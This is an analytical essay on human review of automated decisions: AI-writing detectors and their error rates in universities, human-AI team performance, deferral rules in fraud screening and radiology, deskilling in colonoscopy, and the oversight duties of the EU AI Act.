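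In a white paper on its detector, Turnitin (2024) also mentions burstiness, which measures how much features such as sentence length vary. The company says these two measures miss many subtler patterns, so it trained a classifier on two decades of academic writing and on machine-written texts made to resemble it. The classifier gives each window of five to ten sentences a score between 0 and 1, moving forward one sentence at a time. A sentence's score is the weighted average of the scores of the windows that contain it. If more than 20% of the sentences score above a threshold, the software labels the document AI-generated.

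The percentage a teacher sees is the share of the text that the classifier attributes to AI, so a score of 60% does not mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. The University of Wisconsin-Superior's *Canvas* guide for instructors encourages this misreading by stating that a higher score means the submission is more likely to be AI-generated.

Turnitin's report also highlights suspicious sentences, so it looks like a similarity report, but it gives no sources to compare them with. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026) says an AI score "points to nothing checkable". The teacher can reread a highlighted sentence, but its wording can't prove who wrote it.

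### From the first detectors to the current ones

Around the 2023 launch of Turnitin's AI-writing detector, the company's chief product officer, Chechitelli, gave its false positive rate as less than 1% in *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities*. She left the final decision to instructors, based on their professional judgement and knowledge of their students. Turnitin later tested an updated version on 719,877 student papers from before 2019, and it wrongly flagged 0.51% of them, or about 3,700 papers. It caught 91% of 2,970 documents that were wholly or partly machine-written. The detection rate varied with the language model that produced the text. The updated version caught 77% of texts by GPT-4, while the first version had caught only 40% of them.

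Turnitin's low false positive rate depends partly on not flagging documents with an AI share below 20%, where the company found more false positives. It first put a warning asterisk next to these scores, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). Since July 2024 it has hidden both the number and the highlighting, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. This protects students who happen to write a few predictable sentences, but a student who has a chatbot write 300 words of a 2,000-word essay should also get no flag, because that is only 15% of the text.

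Early independent tests were mostly unfavourable to detectors. Mount Royal University cites a 2023 study by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which none of 14 detectors reached 80% accuracy, and another by Walters, in which false positive rates ranged from zero to 31%. Turnitin cites the same two studies in support of its detector, which had no false positives in either. A detector can have no false positives and still score below 80%, because accuracy also counts the machine-written texts it misses.

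In the best-known study, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of these essays as machine-written, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 non-native essays. When the researchers rewrote the non-native essays with a wider vocabulary, the average share flagged fell by nearly 50 percentage points, as one would expect if the detectors were reacting to low perplexity.

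The 61.3% that critics of detectors still cite does not describe the leading products of 2026. Turnitin reports false positive rates of 0.86% for English learners and 0.87% for native speakers. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides better evidence because it is independent and more recent. The researchers ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The oldest applications were written before ChatGPT was available, so nearly every flag on them must have been false. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay by 0.8% of those applicants, and Pangram by 0.3%. Each applicant submitted five essays, so the rate per essay was lower. The researchers found no sign of a higher rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English-language test.

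Those figures come from strict settings. GPTZero labels each text "human", "mixed" or "AI written" and gives a confidence level. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as flagged only if it was labelled "AI written" with high confidence. When they also counted mixed texts and lower-confidence results, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. They had also removed headers and essay questions beforehand, which changed 865 essays from AI to non-AI. A teacher who uploads a file with the assignment question still in it may get more flags.

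Jabarian and Imas also report good results in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by each of four language models. The ranges below cover six genres, from novels to restaurant reviews.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
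| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| RoBERTa (free, older) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

Jabarian and Imas did not include student essays or Turnitin. For these figures, they also chose the best threshold for each genre after seeing the scores. Pangram's threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels, so a teacher with a new kind of assignment would not know where to set it. On longer passages, though, Pangram also made almost no errors with fixed thresholds.

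*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 machine-written texts. However, a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. Results in other languages may be worse. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles.

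The best commercial detectors probably falsely flag about 1% or fewer of English texts that a person wrote without help. Their sensitivity is less certain outside tests, because editing machine-written text makes it harder to detect.

### Human writing that software has polished

Many students write an essay themselves and then ask a language model to correct the English. The tests above don't include such essays. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before ChatGPT existed. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a light edit by a language model it flagged 64% of them. GPTZero flagged 38% of the edited abstracts. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% after editing and GPTZero flagged 49%.

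Whether these flags are errors depends on the university's rules. If students may use AI to correct their grammar, a flag on a corrected essay is a false accusation. If they may not, the flag is right, although the student did far less wrong than one who had a chatbot write the whole essay. The teacher cannot tell from the score whether a student used AI to correct the grammar or to write the essay.

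Detectors also disagree about polished text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) examines peer reviews that people had written and AI had polished. Pangram classed 74.7% of the harder examples as human, while GPTZero classed only 10.5% as human. GPTZero was therefore stricter here, although Pangram was stricter in the study of abstracts. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different kinds of editing and counted flags differently. But a university could not predict from either study how a detector would classify its own students' polished essays.

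Students may not know that they have used AI. Turnitin acknowledges that its detector will probably flag text from the generative features of Grammarly, a popular writing aid. Mount Royal University points out that most students cannot easily tell those features from Grammarly's ordinary grammar checks.

### How likely is a flag to be right?

*Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) argues that educators should not use detectors even if they work well in tests. Its hypothetical detector catches 90% of machine-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The table applies the formula for positive predictive value, the share of flagged papers that are machine-written, to 1,000 papers. The 20% row is not in the paper's example.

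| Machine-written papers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 20% | 180 | 8 | 95.7% |
| 30% | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

A university does not know which row applies to a given class. Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, which means the offence must be more likely than not to have occurred. Bassett and colleagues conclude that a score cannot meet this standard while the base rate is unknown.

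The conclusion is too strong. With these error rates, a flag is more likely right than wrong as soon as 1.1% of papers are machine-written, and the true share is probably far higher in many courses. The flags themselves allow a rough estimate:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the first six weeks of Turnitin's detector, just under a tenth of 38.5 million submissions scored at least 20%. With Bassett and colleagues' error rates, the base rate of AI writing would be about 10%, and about 91% of flags would be correct. In the 2025 admissions round that Isley and colleagues studied, 56% of applicants had at least one essay flagged by GPTZero, although the programme had banned AI use.

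Bassett and colleagues have a better argument about the error rates. Developers measure false positives on old essays because those were certainly written by people. Students who read machine-written text every day may now write more like it, and nobody can repeat the test on ordinary coursework without knowing who wrote each piece. A university could partly estimate the current error rate by running the detector on essays students wrote under supervision, though people write differently in an exam hall.

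The table also averages over students who write differently. Suppose a fifth of all papers are machine-written, but the detector wrongly flags 10% of the papers that students with a plain, regular style write themselves. If these students use AI as often as everyone else, only 69% of the flags on their work will be right. A student with this style may also get flagged repeatedly, and a teacher could easily mistake the repetition for stronger evidence.

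Even a typical student faces a considerable risk of being wrongly flagged over a degree. If she submits 40 essays and the detector wrongly flags 1% of human work, she has a 33% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

### Can a reader tell without the software?

Chechitelli's advice to rely on professional judgement assumes that teachers can recognise machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested this ability with articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and language models wrote the other half for the same headlines.

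Four of the readers never used language models, or never used them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at an average of 4 out of 5. They tended to take any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

Five other readers, who often used language models for writing and editing, did far better on the same articles. They caught 92.7% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. Their majority vote was wrong only once across a total of 300 articles in five rounds. They knew which words and stock structures the models overuse, and that people make more grammatical mistakes than the models do.

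A single experienced reader was less reliable than the group. One of the five wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles in the second round. Another relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human author, and so caught only five of 30 articles by a newer model, o1-pro. The researchers had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of one reader who had done very well, so the results show what some experienced users can do but are weak evidence about the average one. Professional journalists had written the human articles, and the same readers might misjudge plain student essays more often.

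Each reader cost about $2 per article, so a university could afford five opinions on every flagged essay. The student would then face a vote instead of a percentage, but the readers also wrote a paragraph of reasons for each verdict, which the student could at least respond to.

University staff seem to fall between the two groups. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as machine-written. The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Of the essays they thought more likely to be AI, GPTZero had classed 32% as human. Both figures are measured against GPTZero's labels, so officers were marked wrong when they correctly disagreed with it. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

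### What a second look adds

If a teacher with no experience of AI writing reviews flagged essays as accurately as Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers, she will clear 48% of the false flags and 43% of the correct ones, which is little better than chance. Her agreement with a flag multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.1 (0.567 divided by 0.517), so a flag that was 48% likely to be right becomes 50% likely.

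If an experienced reader's errors were independent of the detector's, her agreement would multiply the odds by about 23 and raise the same 48% to 95%. Their errors probably aren't independent, because the same features of a formulaic but honest essay may lead both to classify it as machine-written. The chest X-ray radiologists had a similar problem when they counted the software's prediction as new evidence although it came from the same image.

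The flag may also change how the teacher reads the essay. Bassett and colleagues argue that once staff have seen a score, they look for supposed hallmarks of AI, such as tidy lists or the phrase "in conclusion", and overlook signs that point the other way. They did no experiment to test this, but it is plausible, since radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often gave the category that the software suggested even when it was wrong. Researchers could test it by giving teachers the same essays with randomly assigned scores.

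Staff sometimes run the essay through a second detector. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 articles that Pangram had flagged as AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human, but it classed only 10 of the other 500 as AI. A second detector can therefore raise doubts about a flag. Agreement between the two is harder to interpret because, as Bassett and colleagues rightly say, detectors share weaknesses. It should still be some evidence that they are correct if they do not always make the same mistakes.

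A teacher can look for evidence that does not depend on style, starting with the references. If a source does not exist, the student has committed misconduct, whoever invented it. The teacher can also ask the student to explain the argument, if the course rules provide for this. Bassett and colleagues accept such a conversation as part of an assessment, and a student who cannot discuss the work may fail that assessment. They reject most other checks, including comparisons with earlier essays, because students' writing improves. They also reject requests for drafts that the student was never told to keep.

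They also claim that no combination of detector scores, style, missing drafts and confessions under pressure can make misconduct more likely than not. This contradicts their own example, in which a single flag is right 91% of the time if a tenth of papers are machine-written. Their objection is stronger as an argument about fairness, because a student can answer a charge of copying by pointing to the passage and its source but has no comparable way to answer a detector's percentage score.

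### The "not sole evidence" rule

Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* says the score should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", and many universities have a similar rule. The rule's value depends on what else counts as evidence. If a teacher can satisfy it by adding that the prose sounds mechanical, the second piece of evidence may be worth almost nothing.

Davis (2026), a vice provost at Washington State University, reports in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* that between 2023 and 2025, 33% of hearing-board cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's output was the only evidence. The boards evidently applied the rule against relying on a detector alone, but only after instructors had accused the students and the students had gone through a hearing. The boards rejected the evidence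 without establishing who had written the essays, so the figure does not mean that a third of the accused were innocent. Davis does not give the number of cases or say how many students accepted a penalty without a hearing.

He also estimates that the university received about 1,485 false flags in the autumn term of 2024, which is 1% of the 148,547 assessments Turnitin checked there. This assumes that people wrote all of them. If a fifth were machine-written, a 1% false positive rate would give about 1,190 false flags, and Turnitin's own rate of 0.51% would give about 600. Any of these numbers is large for a university that has to hear each contested case individually.

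### A 100% score in court

*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York ruling, describes what can happen when nobody checks a detector's score. An autistic first-year student brought the case against Adelphi University. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with a history essay. His professor gave the essay a zero and reported him after Turnitin's detector produced a score of 100%. The student denied using AI and submitted results his parents had obtained from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI at 0%. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

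The professor then wrote to the student that he had expected the integrity office to examine the file and reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible unless the student contested the claim again. In the notice, however, the officer wrote that the professor had found the student responsible. When the student appealed, the same officer rejected the appeal and said that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

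In January 2026 the court annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear the student's record. Marber held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the university had denied the student an adviser of his choice, and that it had failed to consider the results from the other detectors. She also criticised the appeal process for letting one person review his own decision. She did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate or whether a university may rely on it. But she treated detector scores as evidence worth considering, at least when they favour the student, since she faulted the university for ignoring the other two results.

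### Universities that switched the detector off

Washington State cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the text-matching software. Davis lists six other American universities that have banned the detector in misconduct cases, including Indiana University and the University of Washington. Vanderbilt University disabled it in 2023 and the Australian National University in 2024. The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using it in September 2025, after the detector scored human-written text as 100% AI in the university's own tests. At Mount Royal University in Calgary, a working group recommended in August 2026 that staff avoid all such tools.

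Other universities have kept the detector as one source of information among several. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool* tells staff that a high score does not prove misconduct, and asks them to consider whether writing in the subject, or the student's own style, is usually formulaic. Detectors are most likely to wrongly flag students who write this way. Geneva College in the United States is less cautious. According to Bassett and colleagues, it investigates any paper that scores 25% or more and advises staff to confirm the result with other detectors.

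Teachers may still suspect AI use after a university drops its detector. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied had never screened essays with a detector, yet its officers gave lower marks to essays they believed were machine-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and GPTZero's verdict. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, each essay that GPTZero flagged was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants. Some of that difference may have other causes. But an applicant whom an officer wrongly suspects gets a lower mark and never learns of the suspicion, so she cannot contest it as the student at Adelphi did.

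## Which division of work makes the human check effective?

The studies of radiologists, analysts and teachers described so far differ too much to compare one by one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In each, researchers measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together.

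The pooled results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine results measured on different scales. People with AI did better than people alone, by a g of 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

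### Better than the person, or better than either?

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with one team's experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of these tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

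The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points with the hotel reviews and by nine with the birds. But the person and the AI together did better than either alone only with the birds. With the reviews, people who made the final decision with the AI's help were four points less accurate than the AI alone.

Testing whether a human check improves a machine's decisions requires comparing the human and machine together with the machine alone. In the pooled experiments, the pair did worse than the AI (by a g of 0.54) where the AI was better than people, and beat both (by 0.46) where people were better than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may also be that the person, who made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, has to make up any gap with the machine before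 the pair can beat it. When the person is already better, any useful help puts the pair ahead of both. In Twilt and colleagues' study, prostate MRI readers improved with AI but still ranked patients less accurately than the software alone.

The comparison with the better of the person and the AI is somewhat harsh, because researchers identify the better one after seeing the results. When the two are about equally good, chance raises the score of whichever comes out ahead. The average also depends on which studies are included. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the pooled experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

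However, a follow-up on generative AI did find a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for studies and extract the results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so extraction errors may remain. They also excluded simple classifiers, the kind of model behind most payment flags.

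Both analyses suggest that dividing the work might help, but the evidence is limited. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain was 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Which cases should go to a person?

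A deferral rule divides the work by case. It sends a case to a person when:

expected loss if the machine decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of the review

The expected loss is the probability of a wrong decision multiplied by the harm that decision would cause. The amount a review saves is the left side minus the right side. If staff can't review every case worth reviewing, they should start with the cases where a review saves the most, or saves the most per minute if some reviews take longer than others.

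Take three invented payments. Suppose that any wrong decision costs the amount of the payment and that a review costs $5.

| Payment | Amount | Machine's chance of error | Machine's expected loss | Analyst's chance of error | Analyst's expected loss | Saved by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | 50% | $20 | 10% | $4 | $11 |
| B | $1,000 | 10% | $100 | 4% | $40 | $55 |
| C | $900 | 30% | $270 | 30% | $270 | −$5 |

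If the analyst has time for only one review, she should choose B, which lowers the total expected loss from $390 to $335. The machine is least certain about A, but little money is at stake there. C has the largest expected loss, but she can judge it no better than the machine can, perhaps because the thief has imitated the customer's habits. Even with unlimited time, she should review only A and B.

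A review band like the online retailer's selects payments by score alone, so it would pick A before B. The full rule also needs the analyst's error rate on each kind of payment. A company can learn that rate only by recording her decisions and finding out later which were right.

### Deferral with artificial analysts and real doctors

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, tested deferral on applications to open a bank account, with limits on how many each analyst could review. The applications and the 50 analysts were artificial, and a formula set each analyst's chance of error on each application. The simplest rule declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, passed the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until they reached their limits, and accepted the rest.

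The researchers' measure of loss counted one accepted fraud as heavily as about 19 wrongly declined applications. The loss was between 746 and 768 with the simple rule and a mixed team of analysts, compared with 918 for the model alone. The researchers then tried to match each application to the analyst least likely to get it wrong, but this gave losses between 765 and 790. They suspect the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts missed which kind. Matching worked better than random assignment in some teams whose errors followed simpler patterns.

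Raising the share of applications that the artificial analysts could review from 20% to 50% made almost no difference. In one scenario the loss fell from 753 to 746, even though artificial analysts never get tired. These figures can't show how much real analysts would add, because a formula determined how good the artificial ones were.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a program that chooses which patients to send to doctors without analysing the images itself. It learns from past patients for whom it has the score from an existing AI product, the decision real doctors made and the correct diagnosis. For each score, it estimates whether the doctors or the AI did better, weighting missed disease and false alarms as the user chooses. Because few patients with cancer have any one score, it smooths the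 estimates across neighbouring scores. It then sends new patients to doctors if their scores fall in a range where the doctors did better.

The researchers tested it on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, of whom 414 had cancer diagnosed within 39 months. Doctors had double-read all the mammograms.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
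| CoDoC, set for higher sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set for higher specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

For every 2,000 women screened, the first CoDoC setting would have found about one more cancer than double reading and raised about 20 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues still count its specificity as no worse than double reading's, because they allowed a margin of five percentage points. That margin is too generous for screening, where one point means about ten women per 1,000. The second setting is more attractive. It found about as many cancers as double reading, with about eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 women, and cut human readings per exam from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

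In a test on chest X-rays from people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial AI products, but not the two strongest. The largest gain was for a product that was barely better than the radiologists. Its specificity rose from 62.7% to 67.7% at nearly the same sensitivity. For the two strongest products, there was almost nothing to gain even when the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves, which gives the best result any rule based on the score could achieve. A hospital could run this calculation on its own past cases before it pays for human review.

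Deferral works best when people and software are good at different cases. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver scarring. The combined system needed 74% to 92% fewer radiologist assessments. How the software measures its uncertainty also affects the workload. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two deferral methods for finding fluid around the lungs. Both had the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, but one sent 36% of patients to a doctor and the other sent 69%.

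The CoDoC results are simulations, and Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop the program, calls the medical settings "hypothetical". The doctors made their decisions while reading ordinary workloads. They might read differently if they received only the deferred mammograms, because they would see cancer more often and know that the software might be unreliable on these cases. Agarwal and colleagues' calculation of who should decide each chest X-ray has the same weakness.

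### Separate roles for radiologists and AI

In a 2025 editorial, the cardiologist Eric Topol and the Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar argue that radiologists and AI should do separate jobs. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar thinks radiologists do not know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. Combining the two opinions on every scan therefore invites both automation bias and automation neglect.

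The editorial proposes three arrangements. The software could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or it could draft the report after she has read the scan. The third option is to divide the scans, with the software handling some alone, a radiologist handling others, and the two sharing the rest. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers the third the most promising. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that he is also a co-founder of a radiology AI company. The editorial calls for pilot programmes to test the arrangements in real clinics.

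The argument for separate roles fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which radiologists did poorly at combining the software's predictions with their own. But when the roles are separate, nobody checks for some errors, such as missed cancers in scans that the software clears by itself. And if the software prepares the patient's history and leaves out an earlier biopsy, the radiologist may misread the scan.

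Another objection is that people need ordinary cases to keep their skill. Radiologists learn how much healthy breasts vary by seeing thousands of them, and trainees need easy scans before hard ones. If software takes all the clear cases, the next generation of radiologists may be worse at the difficult ones that remain and less able to tell when the software is wrong. A clinic could avoid some of this by giving radiologists a random share of the clear cases, though this would save less time.

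### Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

The nearest clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

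The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 points while in use. If both figures held, a clinic that used AI for half its patients would raise its overall detection rate by only about one point.

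The study does not prove that AI caused the drop, because the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with AI. The patients in the second period were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may have contributed. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation and longer-term trends as possible explanations.

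If AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and so searched less actively on days without AI. They might be able to correct that habit quickly. It may not be a loss of skill, since doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, at about 0.06, so the doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths.

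A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
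| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their rate afterwards looks higher than before, but the difference almost vanished when adjusted for patients and doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, so the later rate mostly reflects the other four. The doctors were also gaining experience throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

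Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it. The confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 overlaps the Polish interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so both studies are compatible with a modest decline. The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure starts at 5 mm, so it would not detect the same change if the Polish doctors mostly missed very small adenomas. And because AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, they may have had little reason to rely on it.

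Other colonoscopy data point towards improvement. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". So far, the colonoscopy evidence justifies measuring unaided performance regularly but does not show that skill usually declines. None of these studies followed doctors whose software had taken over the ordinary cases entirely, as it would under some forms of role separation.

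### Judging first, and choosing the threshold

A reviewer who records her own opinion before seeing the machine's answer has at least examined the case without its influence. PRAIM's safety net worked this way. Because its alerts could only add a suspicion, a missing alert could not lead a radiologist to dismiss something she had already found, which may have happened to the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. But PRAIM had no comparison group that saw the alerts first, so we can't tell how much the order contributed to the extra cancers found.

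If fraud analysts judged a payment before seeing its score, they would also lose some of the time they saved when they saw the score from the start. Judging first would not teach reviewers how to combine their own opinion with the machine's. A teacher could adopt it with almost no extra work by marking an essay before opening the detector's report.

The best threshold for the software alone may be wrong once a person reviews its flags, because the extra work from a lower threshold depends on how long each additional false alarm takes to check. An editor at *Genetics in Medicine* could reasonably lower the similarity threshold from 15% to 10% if reading a harmless report takes a minute, but a bank that has to telephone each customer might decide against lowering its own threshold. Reviewers may also change their standards, as the radiologists in Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study did when their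 balance of misses and false alarms moved towards the software's. An organisation should therefore measure how well the reviewer and software perform together at each threshold it is considering.

### Measuring attention and missed cases

Planting cases with known answers shows whether reviewers are still paying attention. Evans and colleagues showed that this is possible in a working clinic, using 50 cancers. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If an analyst catches seven of ten planted frauds, her true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so small tests can't fairly rank individuals.

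The planted cases should include some that the machine wrongly flagged and some that it wrongly passed. Otherwise, a reviewer who always agrees with the machine would get a perfect score. Staff also have to remove planted cases before anyone acts on them, so that no patient is called back and no account is frozen because of a test. Evans and colleagues used planted cases to measure performance, but did not test whether reviewers become more careful when they know that some cases are tests.

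Planted cases cannot be used to estimate how many real cases the software fails to flag. Someone has to examine a sample of the unflagged cases, which works much better in some fields than in others. At the 15% threshold, the journal would have left 278 manuscripts unread, ten of them plagiarised, so a random sample of 100 would contain three or four plagiarised ones. In breast screening, a sample of 1,000 exams that the software classed as normal would usually contain no cancers, so a programme learns more by tracking interval cancers.

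When real cases are rare, reviewers can sample more items that score just below the threshold and fewer that score very low, then weight the results to estimate the total. They still need some very low-scoring items, because a well-disguised fraud may be among them.

Sampling also supplies the information a deferral rule needs. CoDoC could compare doctors with the AI because doctors had judged every case. Once a hospital lets software decide some scans alone, it stops collecting doctors' opinions on them and cannot tell whether a doctor would now do better, for example after a software update. Having radiologists read a random sample of these scans would restore that comparison and give them some ordinary cases to practise on.

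### Limiting the workload and returning results

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer should reduce fatigue, but neither the retailer's experiments nor the mammography studies varied the workload to test this. In *FiFAR*, having artificial analysts review more applications hardly reduced the loss, which suggests another reason for a limit. A limit also requires deciding what to do with the cases beyond it. Michigan's unemployment agency let them wait, which hurt people who might have been owed benefits. A bank can instead approve or decline them automatically, starting with those where a review would save the least.

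Reviewers can learn from their mistakes only if they find out about them, and the feedback they get without deliberate follow-up is often one-sided. Fraud analysts hear mostly about the frauds they approved, so experience may teach them to decline too much. Radiologists hear about their false alarms long before their missed cancers, which could make them too reluctant to recall patients. Balanced feedback would include both false alarms and missed cases.

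Showing reviewers the cases in which they and the machine disagreed, and which was right, would be especially useful. Such feedback might have helped the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment allow for the overlap between the software's predictions and their own readings, but the experiment did not test this. A university rarely learns who wrote an essay suspected of being AI-written, so it would have to train its reviewers on essays whose authorship it already knows.

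## What does the law require of the human check, and who answers for an error?

Laws on human review mostly govern whether a person takes part in a decision and what she must be able to do. They contain much less about how well she must carry out the review. The most detailed rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that places extra duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" systems.

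### What an overseer must be able to do

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people given this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
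- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

Article 14 requires people to check every output only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Software that cleared some mammograms by itself could therefore comply if someone monitored it and could overrule or stop it. The article also sets no limit on an overseer's caseload and does not require anyone to test whether she catches errors. If she has only a few seconds per case, she may not have time to find a reason to overrule the software, even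 with full authority to do so.

For automation bias, the law requires only that awareness be made possible, and people who know about the bias may still be subject to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism is fair because a hospital controls many of the likely causes, including workload, case mix and whether radiologists see the AI's answer before forming their own.

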